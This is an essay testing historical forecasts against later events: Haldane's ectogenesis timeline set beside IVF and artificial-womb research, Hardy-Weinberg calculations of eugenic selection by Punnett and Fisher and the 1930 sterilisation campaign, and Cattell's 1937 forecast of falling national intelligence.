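Haldane drew on two lines of experiment, both concerning the very beginning of pregnancy. The English embryologist Walter Heape had moved rabbit embryos from one female to another, first obtaining live young in 1890 (Haldane's essay gives the year as 1901). In 1913 Albert Brachet kept rabbit embryos growing in serum for some days.

The next advance came about a decade after the lecture. Pincus and Enzmann (1934), at Harvard, described two experiments with rabbits in *Can Mammalian Eggs Undergo Normal Development In Vitro?*. In one, they took ten unfertilised eggs from a female, left them with sperm for twenty minutes and moved them into a foster mother, who gave birth to seven young 33 days later. They had mated her with a sterilised male from a spotted breed to prepare her for pregnancy. None of the young had spots, which suggested that he was not the father. Pincus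 and Enzmann believed this was the first certain proof that mammalian eggs could be fertilised outside the body.

Later embryologists doubted that Pincus and Enzmann had fertilised rabbit eggs outside the body. In 1951 Min Chueh Chang and Colin Austin independently found that sperm must spend some hours in the female tract before they can fertilise an egg. Haldane could not have allowed for this delay in 1923 because it was still unknown. Pincus and Enzmann had used sperm straight from the male, so fertilisation may have happened inside the foster mother, by sperm transferred with the eggs. In 1959 Chang produced the first young generally accepted as the result of rabbit IVF.

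The second Harvard experiment was a better test of growth outside the body. Pincus and Enzmann kept five normally fertilised eggs in culture flasks for twenty hours, then transferred them to a foster mother, which bore two young. Twenty hours is less than 3% of a rabbit's pregnancy.

Robert Edwards and Barry Bavister fertilised human eggs in the laboratory in 1968, a ratio of 1.6 against Haldane's date of 1951. Edwards and the surgeon Patrick Steptoe needed ten more years to achieve a birth. They took an egg from the woman who wanted the child and returned the embryo to her womb, so they did not have to grow the fetus outside the body. Haldane's method was instead to keep a whole ovary alive in fluid, where it would release an egg every month for up to twenty years.

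### Growing the embryo in a dish

Embryo culture has improved a good deal since then. When British law limited research on human embryos to the first 14 days in 1990, nobody could keep one alive in the laboratory that long. Researchers have now reached the limit, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, which recommends extending it to 30 days. The law therefore explains very little of the delay since 1951. It also applies only to human embryos, and nobody has grown a pig or a mouse outside the body from conception to birth either.

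*De-extinction technology and its application to conservation* reports that researchers have supported mouse embryos in culture outside the body from about day 5 to day 11, or roughly half of a mouse pregnancy. It lists a working placenta among the main things still missing.

A very small embryo can absorb oxygen and food through its surface from the fluid around it. If it doubles in length while keeping its shape, its surface grows fourfold and its volume eightfold, so each gram of tissue has half as much surface to feed it. The embryo soon needs blood to carry oxygen and food inward, and an organ where the blood can collect them. In Haldane's essay, Clark raises his pig in "Kehlmann's solution", as if the right fluid would be enough. This was a mechanism error, and an understandable one for a biochemist whose evidence came from embryos small enough to live in serum.

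### Replacing the placenta

The placenta supplies oxygen and food, removes waste, and makes hormones that the fetus needs to grow. The embryo builds most of it, but can do so only by burrowing into the lining of the womb. In humans, the embryo's cells open up the mother's arteries so that her blood flows around the placenta's branches, a blood supply that an embryo in a flask lacks.

Researchers have made more progress with the later part of pregnancy, when they can connect an artificial lung to the blood vessels of the umbilical cord. In 1958 Björn Westin and his colleagues used this method to keep seven human fetuses, all too young to survive birth, alive for up to 12 hours. *Artificial Womb Technology for Extremely Premature Neonates* (De Bie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that interest fell in the 1970s as drugs and ventilators for premature babies improved, then returned in the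 1990s when doctors saw the limits of those treatments.

The best-known result came from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia in 2017. Its surgeons moved fetal lambs into sealed bags of artificial amniotic fluid 106 to 117 days into a pregnancy that lasts about 147. Each lamb's heart pumped its blood through an oxygenator, so the system needed no mechanical pump. Some lambs lived this way for up to 28 days, and their lungs developed normally. Bashier, Balhamar and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Womb Technology*, warn that the four-week figure comes from a single study and is not a standard that others can reliably reproduce. The Philadelphia group has since managed 21 days with smaller lambs. The longest run that Bashier and colleagues list for pigs, the animal in Haldane's timetable, is five days.

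Supplying oxygen proved easier than replacing the placenta's other functions. A team from Japan and Australia supported lambs of about 650 grams, close to the weight of the human babies the device is for, for up to 14 days. The lambs' lungs, livers and kidneys were lighter than those of lambs that had stayed in the womb, and one of seven had visible brain injury. De Bie and colleagues suggest several causes for the poor growth, including the loss of growth factors from the placenta, the steroids given for low blood pressure, and incomplete knowledge of a fetal lamb's nutritional needs.

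Human use faces two further difficulties. The umbilical vessels of a very premature baby are tiny and fragile, so tubes are hard to insert reliably. Blood also tends to clot in artificial circuits, and the drugs that prevent clotting can cause bleeding in the brain. The lamb results are somewhat too encouraging about this bleeding risk, because the part of the brain most likely to bleed matures earlier in lambs than in humans.

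### The position in late 2026

The groups building these devices want to help babies born at around 22 to 26 weeks, and none is trying to replace pregnancy. The US FDA (2023) described the devices as treatments for extremely premature infants when it asked its advisers how a first human study might work. Scientific American's *Artificial Womb Trials in Humans Could Start Soon* appeared the same year. By then, the company developing the Philadelphia device had raised $100 million. More than three years later, no human trial appears to have begun.

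A Barcelona team now seems closest. Europa Press's *Desarrollan una placenta artificial donde los fetos prematuros pueden sobrevivir 21 días* (2026) reports a July 2026 press conference at which the team said it could regularly keep fetal lambs alive for 14 days and had reached 21 at most. A sheep named Gaia was developing normally more than a year after leaving the device. The project's leader, Eduard Gratacós, compared the machine to an aeroplane that can fly but is not yet safe for passengers. In September the team expected a first test in humans in two or three years, according to Onda Cero's *Así funciona la placenta artificial que busca evitar secuelas en prematuros extremos* (2026). El Español's *La incubadora líquida que reproduce las funciones del útero materno para neonatos* (2026) reports that by November the team's spin-off company was completing preparations for a first clinical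 trial.

Matt Kemp, who leads the Australian work, is much more cautious, and in Xinhua's *Researchers working on artificial placentas for premature babies* (2026) he puts clinical use at least 10 to 15 years away. He hopes to give premature babies another three or four weeks of womb-like growth. He and the Barcelona team may disagree less than it seems, since a device can enter its first trial many years before hospitals use it routinely.

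Ordinary incubators have also shortened the part of pregnancy that must take place in the womb. They existed well before Haldane's lecture. At the Berlin exhibition of 1896, Alexandre Lion charged visitors to see babies in his incubators, in a show whose name Lancaster University's *Ectogenesis* translates as "The Child Hatchery". By 2022, 36% of American babies born at 22 weeks and treated survived to leave hospital, although De Bie and colleagues put survival without disability at about 6%.

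Together, these results leave about 18 of the 38 weeks between fertilisation and birth, nearly half, for which nobody has a substitute for the womb. Laboratories can keep a human embryo alive for the first two weeks. A baby born at 22 weeks is about 20 weeks past fertilisation, because doctors count weeks of pregnancy from the mother's last period.

### A chain of problems treated as one

Haldane correctly predicted that sustaining an embryo outside the body would be harder than fertilising the egg, but he underestimated how much harder. In his essay, Dupont and Schwarz fertilise the eggs without trouble, while the "nutrition and support" of the embryo is "more difficult, and was only solved in the fourth year". In reality, the problem remains unsolved 58 years after Edwards and Bavister fertilised human eggs, at least 14.5 times the four years Haldane allowed.

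Complete ectogenesis cannot be achieved until its slowest part is. Success with the first part is therefore little help in predicting when the last will come, unless the same technique solves both. Researchers can know which fluid keeps a day-old embryo alive without knowing how to connect a ten-week-old fetus to a blood supply.

Suppose ectogenesis requires five independent advances, each with an 80% chance of arriving by 1951. The chance that all five arrive in time is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A forecaster who treats ectogenesis as one problem and gives it an 80% chance has more than doubled the probability.

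The calculation treats the five advances as independent, which advances rarely are. A good decade for embryology, or one well-funded programme, would improve the chances of all five. If they always succeeded or failed together, the chance of getting all five would be 80%. The true figure would usually lie between that and the calculated one. Anyone can also make a forecast look hopeless by dividing it into enough steps, and some steps turn out to be unnecessary, as the everlasting ovary was for IVF.

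Difficulty may not explain all of the delay. IVF removed one of the strongest reasons to build an artificial womb by giving many infertile couples a child without one. No large programme has attempted complete ectogenesis. The Barcelona project had a narrower aim and cost €7.65 million over five years. More money would probably have brought partial success sooner, but it seems very unlikely that it would have brought complete ectogenesis by 1951, when no one had yet fertilised a human egg in a dish.

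### Haldane's other forecasts

Elsewhere in the lecture, Haldane made several forecasts in his own voice. They are a useful comparison because nobody can dismiss them as a student's fantasy.

Haldane thought that menopause came from the sudden failure of "a definite chemical substance produced by the ovary". He wrote that once chemists could isolate and make it, a woman would age as gradually as the average man. Researchers identified oestrogen in the year of his lecture. Chemists isolated one form of it in 1929, and doctors were prescribing oestrogens for menopause by the 1940s. Haldane was right that the treatment was feasible, and he was right about most of the mechanism. The benefit was smaller than he expected, since oestrogen relieves hot flushes and slows bone loss but does not delay ageing in general. A large American trial in 2002 also found that a common combination of hormones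 raised the risk of breast cancer, and many women stopped taking it.

Haldane called it a "fairly safe prophecy" that light would cost a fiftieth as much within 50 years. He reasoned that lamps were hot bodies and that 95% of their radiation was invisible and so wasted. Even a perfect lamp could therefore give only 20 times as much light for the same energy, so energy would also have to become two and a half times cheaper. By 1973 the price of electricity had fallen several times over after inflation, but the household bulb was still a hot wire and had barely improved. Fluorescent tubes gave about five times as much light per watt. The price of light had fallen perhaps tenfold in homes and several times more than that in offices lit by tubes, so the forecast was a near miss. LED lamps have since brought the price below his target.

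Haldane expected wind power to arrive much later than it did. He imagined England 400 years later covered in metal windmills, with the surplus power splitting water into hydrogen and oxygen, which would be stored as liquids in huge underground tanks. England's first commercial wind farm opened in Cornwall in 1991, after 68 of the 400 years, a ratio of 0.17. By 2024 wind supplied about 30% of Britain's electricity. Hydrogen tanks do not exist on the scale he imagined, but wind power was useful without them because gas-fired power stations could fill in on calm days. Haldane also expected the exhaustion of the coalfields to force the change, but Britain still had plenty of coal in the ground when it closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024.

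Haldane allowed 120 years, "but not much more", for factories to make a completely satisfactory diet from materials such as coal and atmospheric nitrogen. That deadline is 2043. A Finnish company already sells protein from bacteria that feed on hydrogen, carbon dioxide and ammonia, but only in tiny quantities, and farms still produce nearly all of the world's food. The forecast will almost certainly fail. His forecast that sugar and starch would be about as cheap as sawdust within a century has already failed.

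Nuclear energy is the clearest case in which Haldane was too doubtful. He wrote that he did "not much believe" in its commercial possibility, on "thermodynamical grounds" that he did not explain. Physicists discovered the neutron in 1932 and nuclear fission in 1938, and Calder Hall in Cumberland began supplying the British grid in 1956. Reactors have been selling electricity for seventy years, which is hard to reconcile with his doubt, although the industry has relied heavily on governments.

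Haldane's forecasts tended to be more accurate when he worded them more confidently. He said that aluminium would "certainly" become at least the second most important industrial metal, and it is now second to iron. His "fairly safe" forecast about light nearly came true on time. He said only "probably" about ectogenesis and synthetic food, and both are far behind schedule. These are too few claims to measure his calibration, but they are a reason not to quote his ectogenesis dates as if he had been sure of them.

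### Errors in both directions

Haldane's forecasts for ectogenesis, food and infectious disease were too early. In his imaginary student's account, infectious disease practically disappears from the world after 1958, but smallpox is still the only human disease that anyone has eradicated. His forecast for wind power was too late, and he was too doubtful about nuclear power. A simple correction, such as doubling every period he allowed, would make the IVF date almost exactly right but the wind forecast worse.

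Haldane was most optimistic about biology. He told the Heretics that the centre of scientific interest had moved to biology from physics and chemistry, and he called the biologist the most romantic figure on earth. Someone who thinks his own field is about to transform the world may well predict its advances too early and those in other fields too late. The aluminium and lighting forecasts fit this pattern less well, because he was confident about both and neither was about biology.

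Asking how much of each technology already worked in 1923 is at least as useful. Haldane allowed 400 years for the windmills and only 28 for a child born outside the body, although the windmills were closer to working. In the 1890s the Danish teacher Poul la Cour had used a windmill to split water and lit a school with the hydrogen, so wind power mainly needed better and cheaper machines. But no one had kept a mammal embryo growing outside the body for more than a few days or knew how to replace a placenta.

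## Checking the arithmetic of eliminating hereditary defects

Eugenicists often forecast that a hereditary defect would soon disappear if people who had it stopped having children. Anyone could check this with school algebra, whereas Haldane's dates for ectogenesis depended on experiments that nobody had yet done. In 1912 Charles Davenport wrote that keeping "defectives" apart from society during their reproductive years would reduce their number to "practically nothing" in a single generation (quoted in Diane Paul, *A Statistical Viewpoint on the Testing of Historical Hypotheses*, 2001).

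This forecast is conditional on a policy that no country ever adopted in full. But Davenport also believed that feeble-mindedness was a recessive trait, and by 1912 there was a simple rule for calculating how such a policy would affect recessive traits.

### The Hardy-Weinberg rule

The English mathematician G. H. Hardy and the German physician Wilhelm Weinberg worked out the rule independently in 1908. Suppose a gene has a normal version and a variant, and the variant makes up a fraction q of all the copies in the population. Normal copies make up the rest, p = 1 − q. If people choose partners without regard to this gene, a child's two copies are like two random draws from the pool. The population then divides as follows:

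- p² of people have two normal copies.
- 2pq are carriers, with one copy of each kind.
- q² have two copies of the variant and, if it is recessive, show the trait.

With this rule, one can estimate the number of carriers from the number of affected people. If 1 person in 100 is affected, q² is 0.01, so q is 0.1 and 18% of people are carriers, or 18 for each affected person. If 1 person in 10,000 is affected, q is 0.01 and about 2% of people are carriers, or 198 for each affected person.

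### What happens when affected people have no children

Suppose that nobody who shows the trait has children. The next generation's parents are then the people with two normal copies (p²) and the carriers (2pq). Only the carriers have the variant, and it makes up half of their copies, so its new frequency is

pq ÷ (p² + 2pq) = q ÷ (p + 2q) = q ÷ (1 + q)

The last step works because p and q add up to 1. Repeating the calculation for a second generation gives q/(1 + 2q), and after n generations the frequency is q/(1 + nq).

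The formula is easier to use in terms of 1/q, which rises by exactly 1 in each generation. It is 31.6 when 1 person in 1,000 is affected and 100 when 1 in 10,000 is affected. Reducing the frequency of the defect from the first level to the second therefore takes 68.4 generations, or about 2,000 years.

The same formula can give results that look much more encouraging. If 1 person in 100 is affected at the start, q falls from 0.1 to 0.0909 in one generation. The proportion affected is q², so it falls from 1% to 0.826%, a drop of 17.4%.

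| Affected at the start | Carriers | Fall after one generation | Fall after three generations | Generations to halve the cases | Generations to cut them tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 18% | 17.4% | 40.8% | 4 | 22 |
| 3 in 1,000 | 10.4% | 10.1% | 26.2% | 8 | 39 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.1% | 6.0% | 16.6% | 13 | 68 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 5.7% | 41 | 216 |

Davenport's forecast fails even in the top row, where about 83% of cases remain after one generation. He could have been right only if nearly every affected child had an affected parent. But under his own theory of inheritance, most affected children would have had two healthy carrier parents.

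### East and Punnett count the carriers

The Harvard geneticist Edward East drew attention to the carriers in his 1917 paper *Hidden feeble-mindedness*. Aylward and colleagues report that he estimated that 3 Americans in 1,000 were feeble-minded and stated that they had inherited a Mendelian recessive. On those figures, about a tenth of the population were carriers. It is surprising that East accepted a single gene so readily, since in 1910 he had been one of the first to explain smoothly varying traits by several genes acting together.

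Reginald Punnett took up East's figures later the same year. In 1912 he had told a eugenics congress in London that feeble-mindedness was a promising target for elimination. Now, with help from Hardy, he calculated how long elimination would take if every affected person stopped having children. He found that it would take 22 generations to go from 1 case in 100 to 1 in 1,000, another 68 to reach 1 in 10,000 and another 216 to reach 1 in 100,000. He wrote that going from East's 3 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 would take "something over 250 generations, or about 8000 years". The formula gives 298 generations, slightly more than he estimated.

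Punnett also expected cases to fall eventually to 1 in a million, but his calculation left out new mutations. If one normal copy in 100,000 turns into the variant each generation, the decline stops at about 1 case in 100,000, because mutation then creates new copies as fast as the policy removes old ones.

Punnett repeated the argument in a magazine in 1925, and it reached readers as far away as New Zealand. *The Feeble-Minded* (1928), a column in the Hauraki Plains Gazette, gave the figures of 68 and 216 generations and added that the "laws of heredity" of 1925 might have been overturned by then. Mendel's laws have lasted well, but the argument's weak point was the assumption that feeble-mindedness was a single trait to which they applied.

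Opponents of eugenics quoted Punnett's calculation, but Punnett was a eugenicist and did not conclude that the aim was hopeless. He proposed finding the carriers and restricting their reproduction instead. He and East suspected the variant might not be fully recessive, in which case carriers might show some slight sign of it. Restricting carriers' reproduction would have affected about one person in ten for a single condition. Applying the policy to every such condition would have been absurd in scale, because Penrose (1946) thought about two people in three carried at least one serious recessive defect.

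### Fisher's reply

Ronald Fisher answered Punnett in a short article in *The Eugenics Review* in 1924. According to *Defective data* (Aylward and McGuire, 2025), leaders of the Eugenics Society had encouraged him to write it because pamphlets against sterilisation were using Punnett's numbers. Fisher kept Punnett's assumptions and his starting point of 1 case in 100, but he gave the percentage fall in each generation instead of the number of generations needed for each tenfold fall. This produced the figures of 17.4% for one generation and more than 40% for three.

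Fisher and Punnett were describing the same curve, which is steep at first and then flattens. Punnett asked how long it would take to make the condition very rare, while Fisher asked how much the next generation would gain. Fisher's question is more useful to a government, since hardly any policy lasts 68 generations. But his 17.4% depended on a starting frequency more than three times East's estimate. He also gave a figure for 3 in 1,000, which Bodmer, Bailey and colleagues (2021) quote as "over 11%" in *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher*. The correct figure is 10.1%. He would have got 11.3% if he had divided the fall by the later number of cases instead of the earlier one.

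Fisher then attacked the assumptions. He wrote that "no responsible authority" would claim that all feeble-minded people were genetically alike. He thought that any one of several genes might be enough to cause the condition, and that many others might decide borderline cases. He also rejected the assumption of random mating. He argued that people mostly married within their social class and that the feeble-minded "undoubtedly gravitate to the lowest social stratum", so they would often have children with each other or with carriers.

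Mating of this kind makes selection work faster. Suppose 1 person in 100 is affected overall, but all copies of the variant are found in a tenth of the population whose members marry only each other. Within that group, 1 person in 10 is affected and q is 0.316. If the affected people have no children, cases fall by 42% in one generation instead of 17.4%. Fisher believed the defect was concentrated in a limited number of families in much this way, and concluded that progress could be as fast as any that medicine might achieve against treatable diseases.

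The mathematics of this argument is sound, but the evidence was poor. Fisher relied on family histories collected by the American psychologist Henry Goddard, which Leonard Darwin had given him. One would expect to find poor families with many members classed as feeble-minded if a gene were concentrated among them, but also if poverty, illness and bad schooling were holding the children back. Fisher could not use his calculation to distinguish between the two explanations.

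### Whether eugenics rested on an elementary mistake

Many textbooks say that the Hardy-Weinberg rule showed eugenics to be futile. The Eugenics Archive's *Criticism of Eugenics* gives a version of this view but adds that most geneticists still thought affected people should not reproduce. Paul and the biologist Hamish Spencer disputed the textbook account in a 1998 chapter, *Did Eugenics Rest on an Elementary Mistake?*, and Paul made the case again in 2001.

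Their first objection is that the calculations came before the laws. Hardy and Weinberg published in 1908 and Punnett in 1917, but Germany, Japan and the Scandinavian countries adopted sterilisation laws between 1933 and 1940. Most of the people who worked out what the rule meant for eugenics were also eugenicists themselves, and they kept the policy even after giving up the claim that one or two generations would be enough. The American geneticist Herbert Jennings, who did much to explain to the public how slowly selection works, still wrote in his book on human heredity that "every case saved is a gain".

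Paul and Spencer are right that the arithmetic could not settle the matter for someone who thought like Jennings. Davenport's forecast was an elementary mistake, but the case for the programme did not depend on it. But Jennings's remark covers only the benefit of preventing a case, which has to be weighed against the harm to everyone the state confines or sterilises. The rule helps with that comparison. In the bottom row of the table, stopping every affected person from having children prevents 2% of cases in the next generation.

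Many supporters cared little about the genetics. Paul notes that they thought mentally disabled people made bad parents and cost too much to keep in institutions, whatever had caused the disability. She also doubts parts of her own case, because it relies on a few well-known geneticists who may not have been typical, and because a scientific discovery can take decades to affect public opinion. Still, her best evidence is that people have drawn different conclusions from the same rule. In the 1920s most of those who discussed it took it as a reason to hunt for carriers. By the 1970s it seemed to prove that eugenics was pointless, and Paul attributes the change to the higher value people had come to place on individual rights.

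### The evidence for a single gene

Punnett's calculation and Fisher's 17.4% both depend on feeble-mindedness being a single recessive condition. The main evidence for this was the pedigrees Goddard compiled for 327 children at a training school in Vineland, New Jersey. *Feeble-mindedness*, a 1915 review by the editor of the *Journal of Heredity*, called Goddard's work by far the most noteworthy recent study of the subject. Davenport's Eugenics Record Office had published similar pedigrees, which David Heron attacked in 1913.

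Two parents who both show a recessive trait can pass on only the variant that causes it, so all their children must show the trait too. Heron checked the American tables against this rule and found that they did not fit. The Legacies of Eugenics project's *Heron (1913) Mendelism and the Problem of Mental Defect* reports 10 exceptions among 112 cases in one set of data and 15 among 22 in another. Wrong diagnoses or mistaken paternity might account for the 9% rate in the first set, but hardly for the 68% in the second. Davenport explained the exceptions away with arguments that Heron considered arbitrary.

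Heron also showed how the pedigrees had come to look Mendelian. The office had told its field workers to "make a special search" for the relatives that the theory required. Some people listed as having "died early" appeared elsewhere in the same work as married, with twelve children. He also objected to Davenport's advice that "weakness should marry strength". If the trait was recessive, such marriages would produce healthy-looking carriers and hide the defect for generations.

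Karl Pearson and Gustav Jaederholm followed in 1914 with the results of mental tests. They argued that mental defect shades gradually into normal ability, as the Legacies of Eugenics project also records, and so could not be a separate trait that a person either has or lacks. Some American readers were persuaded. In *The Hygiene of Eugenic Generation*, published that year in *Psychological Clinic*, a clinician called Heron's criticism "annihilating" and said that the field workers he had observed gathered data as unscientifically as Heron had found others tabulated it. These criticisms appeared about three years before East and Punnett based their calculations on the same theory.

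In his best-known study, *The Kallikak Family* (1912), Goddard traced two lines of descent from one soldier of the American Revolution. The line from the soldier's illegitimate son by a supposedly feeble-minded girl was full of misfortune, while the line from his wife was respectable. Goddard classed the illegitimate son as feeble-minded. If the condition was recessive, the son must have inherited one copy of the variant from each parent, so the soldier was a carrier. Barker (1989), in *The Biology of Stupidity*, points out that each of the soldier's seven legitimate children then had an even chance of inheriting the variant, and the chance that all seven escaped it was 1 in 128. On Goddard's own theory, the respectable branch almost certainly carried the variant too.

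Thomas Hunt Morgan raised a broader objection in *Evolution and Genetics* (1925). He asked where feeble-mindedness began and ended, how many different physical defects could produce it, and how much of it was due to syphilis. Until these questions were answered, he did not think any "informed person" would be willing to say how long segregation must last to reduce the numbers much, although Punnett and Fisher had both been willing to do so. Morgan did not oppose every form of selection, and he supposed that eliminating a few extreme disorders might improve the human average. But he thought social reform might deal with part of the trouble more quickly, and he said he would hesitate to lock up all the relatives of affected people on the grounds that a trait might be recessive.

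### What causes intellectual disability

Lionel Penrose did much of the work that Morgan had asked for. He examined 1,280 people at an institution in Colchester and reported in 1938 that their disabilities came from a wide mixture of genetic and environmental causes.

Researchers have since linked well over a thousand genes to intellectual disability, and these conditions would respond very differently to the policy that Punnett and Fisher were modelling:

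- Down syndrome results from an extra copy of chromosome 21. It usually arises by accident when an egg or sperm forms, so nearly all the parents are unaffected.
- New mutations, which neither parent has, are a leading cause of severe disability. They appear afresh in every generation.
- Fragile X syndrome involves a gene on the X chromosome, and women who carry it often have few symptoms or none. James Purdon Martin and Julia Bell described an affected family in 1943, after a mother who was worried about her son had come forward and helped them trace her relatives.
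- Recessive conditions do exist, but each is rare. Phenylketonuria affects about 1 baby in 10,000 in Britain, which puts it in the bottom row of the table.
- Infections such as rubella during pregnancy, alcohol, lack of iodine, very premature birth and lead poisoning can all cause disability without any inherited variant.

Milder disability often has no single cause. Many people with it are at the lower end of the normal range of ability, where many small genetic effects combine with upbringing, health and schooling. Pearson and Jaederholm argued something close to this in 1914.

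Phenylketonuria also undermines the idea that only selection can deal with a genetic defect. Hospitals now test newborns for it, and a child who starts a special diet early usually develops normally. Treatment prevents nearly all serious disability from the condition within one generation, while complete selection would prevent 2% of it.

Punnett's and Fisher's figures therefore contain the same error about mechanism, however good the algebra. In *R. A. Fisher's comment on Otmar von Verschuer in 1948*, Edwards defends his former teacher by arguing that Fisher wrote only that evidence indicated a single factor "capable alone" of producing feeble-mindedness, and that geneticists now know of many such factors. That is fair to the wording of the 1924 article, but it does not justify the 17.4%, because if the cases have many different causes, one frequency for all of them describes no real gene.

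### How 17% became a campaign figure

The Eugenics Society reprinted Fisher's article and distributed thousands of copies. By 1930 it was campaigning to legalise voluntary sterilisation, but many doctors were unconvinced. That June, Frank Gill, who ran a large institution in Lancashire, wrote in *The Lancet* that very few of the parents of its 2,500 inmates were mentally defective. He thought that sterilising every certifiable person 20 or 30 years earlier would have made little difference to the numbers.

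Fisher and five others replied in July that preventing all defectives from having children would reduce mental defect by as much as 17% in a generation, "even on the most unfavourable genetic and social assumptions". But their assumptions were not the most unfavourable. Using East's incidence of 3 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100 lowers the reduction to 10%. The Society was also asking for a voluntary scheme, which might not reach everyone. If only half of the affected people were sterilised, the reduction would be about 9%, even with an incidence of 1 in 100. Cases with no inherited cause would lower it further.

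The number nevertheless suited the Society. Fisher had become a Fellow of the Royal Society the year before, and few doctors could check his work. The Eugenics Society's president, Sir Bernard Mallet, asked him for another pamphlet, "something technical and rather difficult to understand", with a formula or two, to show doctors that genetics was more complicated than they assumed. Fisher did not write it, but the Society put his 17% at the centre of its main pamphlet that summer. Aylward and McGuire argue that the number was useful partly because it was ambiguous. Fisher had calculated what would happen under Punnett's assumptions, but readers could easily take the result as a forecast for Britain.

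The psychiatrist Alfred Tredgold, who chaired the medical committee of the Central Association for Mental Welfare, called the figure an "absurdity". In his experience only about 1 in 20 certified people had parents who were also certified, so sterilisation could prevent at most 5% of cases in a generation. This limit holds whether the cause is genes, poverty or anything else, because stopping affected people from having children prevents only the cases in the next generation that would have had an affected parent.

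Tredgold's estimate also provides a test of Fisher's model. When 1 person in 100 is affected, affected people carry a tenth of all copies of the variant, so each parent of an affected child has a 10% chance of being affected. The chance that at least one parent is affected is therefore 1 − 0.9², or 19%. (The proportion affected falls by slightly less, 17.4%, because total births fall too.) Tredgold's figure of 5% was about a quarter of that, and the non-random mating that Fisher had described would widen the gap. Officials must have missed some affected parents, so 5% was probably too low. But Gill, who judged whether parents could have been certified rather than whether they had been, also found very few. Another likely reason for the gap is that many affected people already had few children. If so, sterilising them would change less than the formula implies.

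This evidence predated 1930. In January 1926, doctors in Tredgold's association said that most defectives had sound parents, according to *Mental Defectives*, a cable report in a New Zealand newspaper. A correspondent in The Spectator's *A Racial Danger* (1926) replied that it did not follow that preventing parenthood would bring no worthwhile benefit. The correspondent was right about the logic, but if only a small proportion of defectives had affected parents, the benefit in the first generation would be small.

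The Society dropped the number within months, mainly because it was hindering the campaign. Mallet told Fisher that Tredgold's association might support the campaign if the figure were dropped. Carlos Blacker, the general secretary, complained to Julian Huxley that Fisher now described it as an academic calculation, meant to correct opponents' use of Punnett, and would not name a figure he thought achievable in practice. The second edition of the pamphlet omitted the number. In October Fisher observed that two months earlier every committee member would have been glad to quote his result, and that now most or all "would be afraid to mention it".

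Parliament rejected the sterilisation bill the following July. A government committee that included Fisher looked at the subject again and reported in 1934. As Barker notes, the committee dismissed Goddard's work as unscientific and said his instructions to his field workers were so slanted that they naturally found what he had told them to look for. Fisher had used Goddard's family histories ten years earlier to argue that selection would work even faster than 17.4% a generation.

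## Testing the forecast that national intelligence would fall

In 1937 the British psychologist Raymond Cattell published a forecast of hereditary decline. He argued that average intelligence was falling throughout the population, by about one IQ point a decade, because less intelligent parents were having more children. Demographers call a difference in the average number of children between groups, for example by test score or class, *differential fertility*. Cattell's forecast did not depend on feeble-mindedness having a single cause. His estimate was precise enough to check, and within 13 years researchers had checked it in Scotland, in ten English districts and in one of the places he had surveyed himself.

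Psychologists scale IQ so that the average is 100. On most modern tests the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread, is 15 points, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

### Cattell's survey of Leicester and Devon

The Eugenics Society sponsored the research, which Cattell described in *The Fight for Our National Intelligence* (1937). He chose Leicester as an industrial city and part of South Devon as a rural district. In the schools there, he gave his own non-verbal tests to the ten-year-olds, 3,700 in all, and recorded how many siblings each child had. In general, children with higher scores had fewer siblings. The children with the most siblings had IQs of 70 to 80 in Leicester and 40 to 60 in Devon.

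Cattell also tested the parents in 100 families. Clever parents tended to have clever children, and he concluded that poverty and malnutrition had little effect on intelligence. The family tests could not show this, because parents provide their children's home as well as their genes.

An article in The Spectator (1937) set out the forecast's two premises. The first was that people with higher intelligence, as measured by tests and not merely inferred from social success, had fewer children. The second was that the ability the tests measured was largely inherited. Earlier evidence had been much weaker. For example, an official report in 1929 had found more than 8 mental defectives per 1,000 people, compared with 4.6 in 1906, but a more thorough search would have raised the count even if nothing else had changed.

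Cattell's estimate amounted to a fall of three IQ points per 30-year generation. He expected the next generation to include 30% more mental defectives and, if conditions stayed the same, half the population to be defective after 300 years. The second forecast assumes a constant decline of one point per decade, which over 300 years would bring the average down to 70, roughly where psychologists drew the line for mental deficiency.

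Newspapers repeated such projections without checking them. *Human Intellect*, a 1939 article by P.M.W. in the New Zealand press, reported a decline of ten points a century, which it said would bring the average person to the level of the "highest grade" of the feeble-minded in about 800 years. At that rate, the average would reach that level in only 300 years and fall to 20 after 800.

The Spectator article also predicted what the decline would do to society. School attainment would fall by about six months in one generation, and special schools would need more places. Juvenile delinquency would keep rising. Too few people would be able to do skilled work, so the rest would face lasting unemployment. "Escapist" best sellers and films might crowd out serious novels and plays.

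### How family size became a forecast

A simple example shows how the two premises produce a decline. Suppose half of all couples have an average IQ of 110 and two children each, while the other half average 90 and have three each. If the children match their parents exactly, the next generation averages (2 × 110 + 3 × 90) ÷ 5 = 98, a fall of two points. If the children are only half as far from 100 as their parents, they average 105 and 95, and the next generation averages 99, a fall of only one point. A forecast that overstates how strongly children inherit their parents' scores will therefore overstate the fall.

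Researchers could seldom test the parents. In *Intelligence and Fertility* (1940), the medical geneticist J. A. Fraser Roberts explained that a teacher would outscore a blacksmith even if the two had scored equally well as children, and that no representative sample of adults would agree to take part. So he and Cattell tested schoolchildren and used the number of siblings each child had to estimate how many children people at each level of ability were having.

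This method misses childless adults, since every schoolchild's parents have at least one child. Suppose a third of the duller couples in the example are childless and the rest have three children each. The duller couples then average two children, the same as the brighter ones, and intelligence does not fall. A researcher visiting the schools would still find three children in each duller family and two in each brighter one, and would predict a decline.

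A reviewer of Cattell's book made this objection in 1937, noting that people of very low intelligence were known to be comparatively infertile. Cattell had admitted that childlessness might vary with intelligence, but he assumed that his estimate was close enough. But in 1962 Higgins, Reed and Reed studied families in Minnesota and found that the link between low IQ and having many children nearly disappeared once they counted the parents' childless siblings.

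Fraser Roberts made his own estimate from schoolchildren in Bath. Among the brightest 4%, a quarter were only children and 16% had four or more siblings. Among the dullest 8%, the figures were 7% and 51%. He calculated a fall of a little more than 1.5 points a generation on the standard Binet test. He thought this agreed with Cattell's figure of three points, because Cattell's test spread the scores more widely, so three of its points were worth only 1.5 to 2 on the Binet scale.

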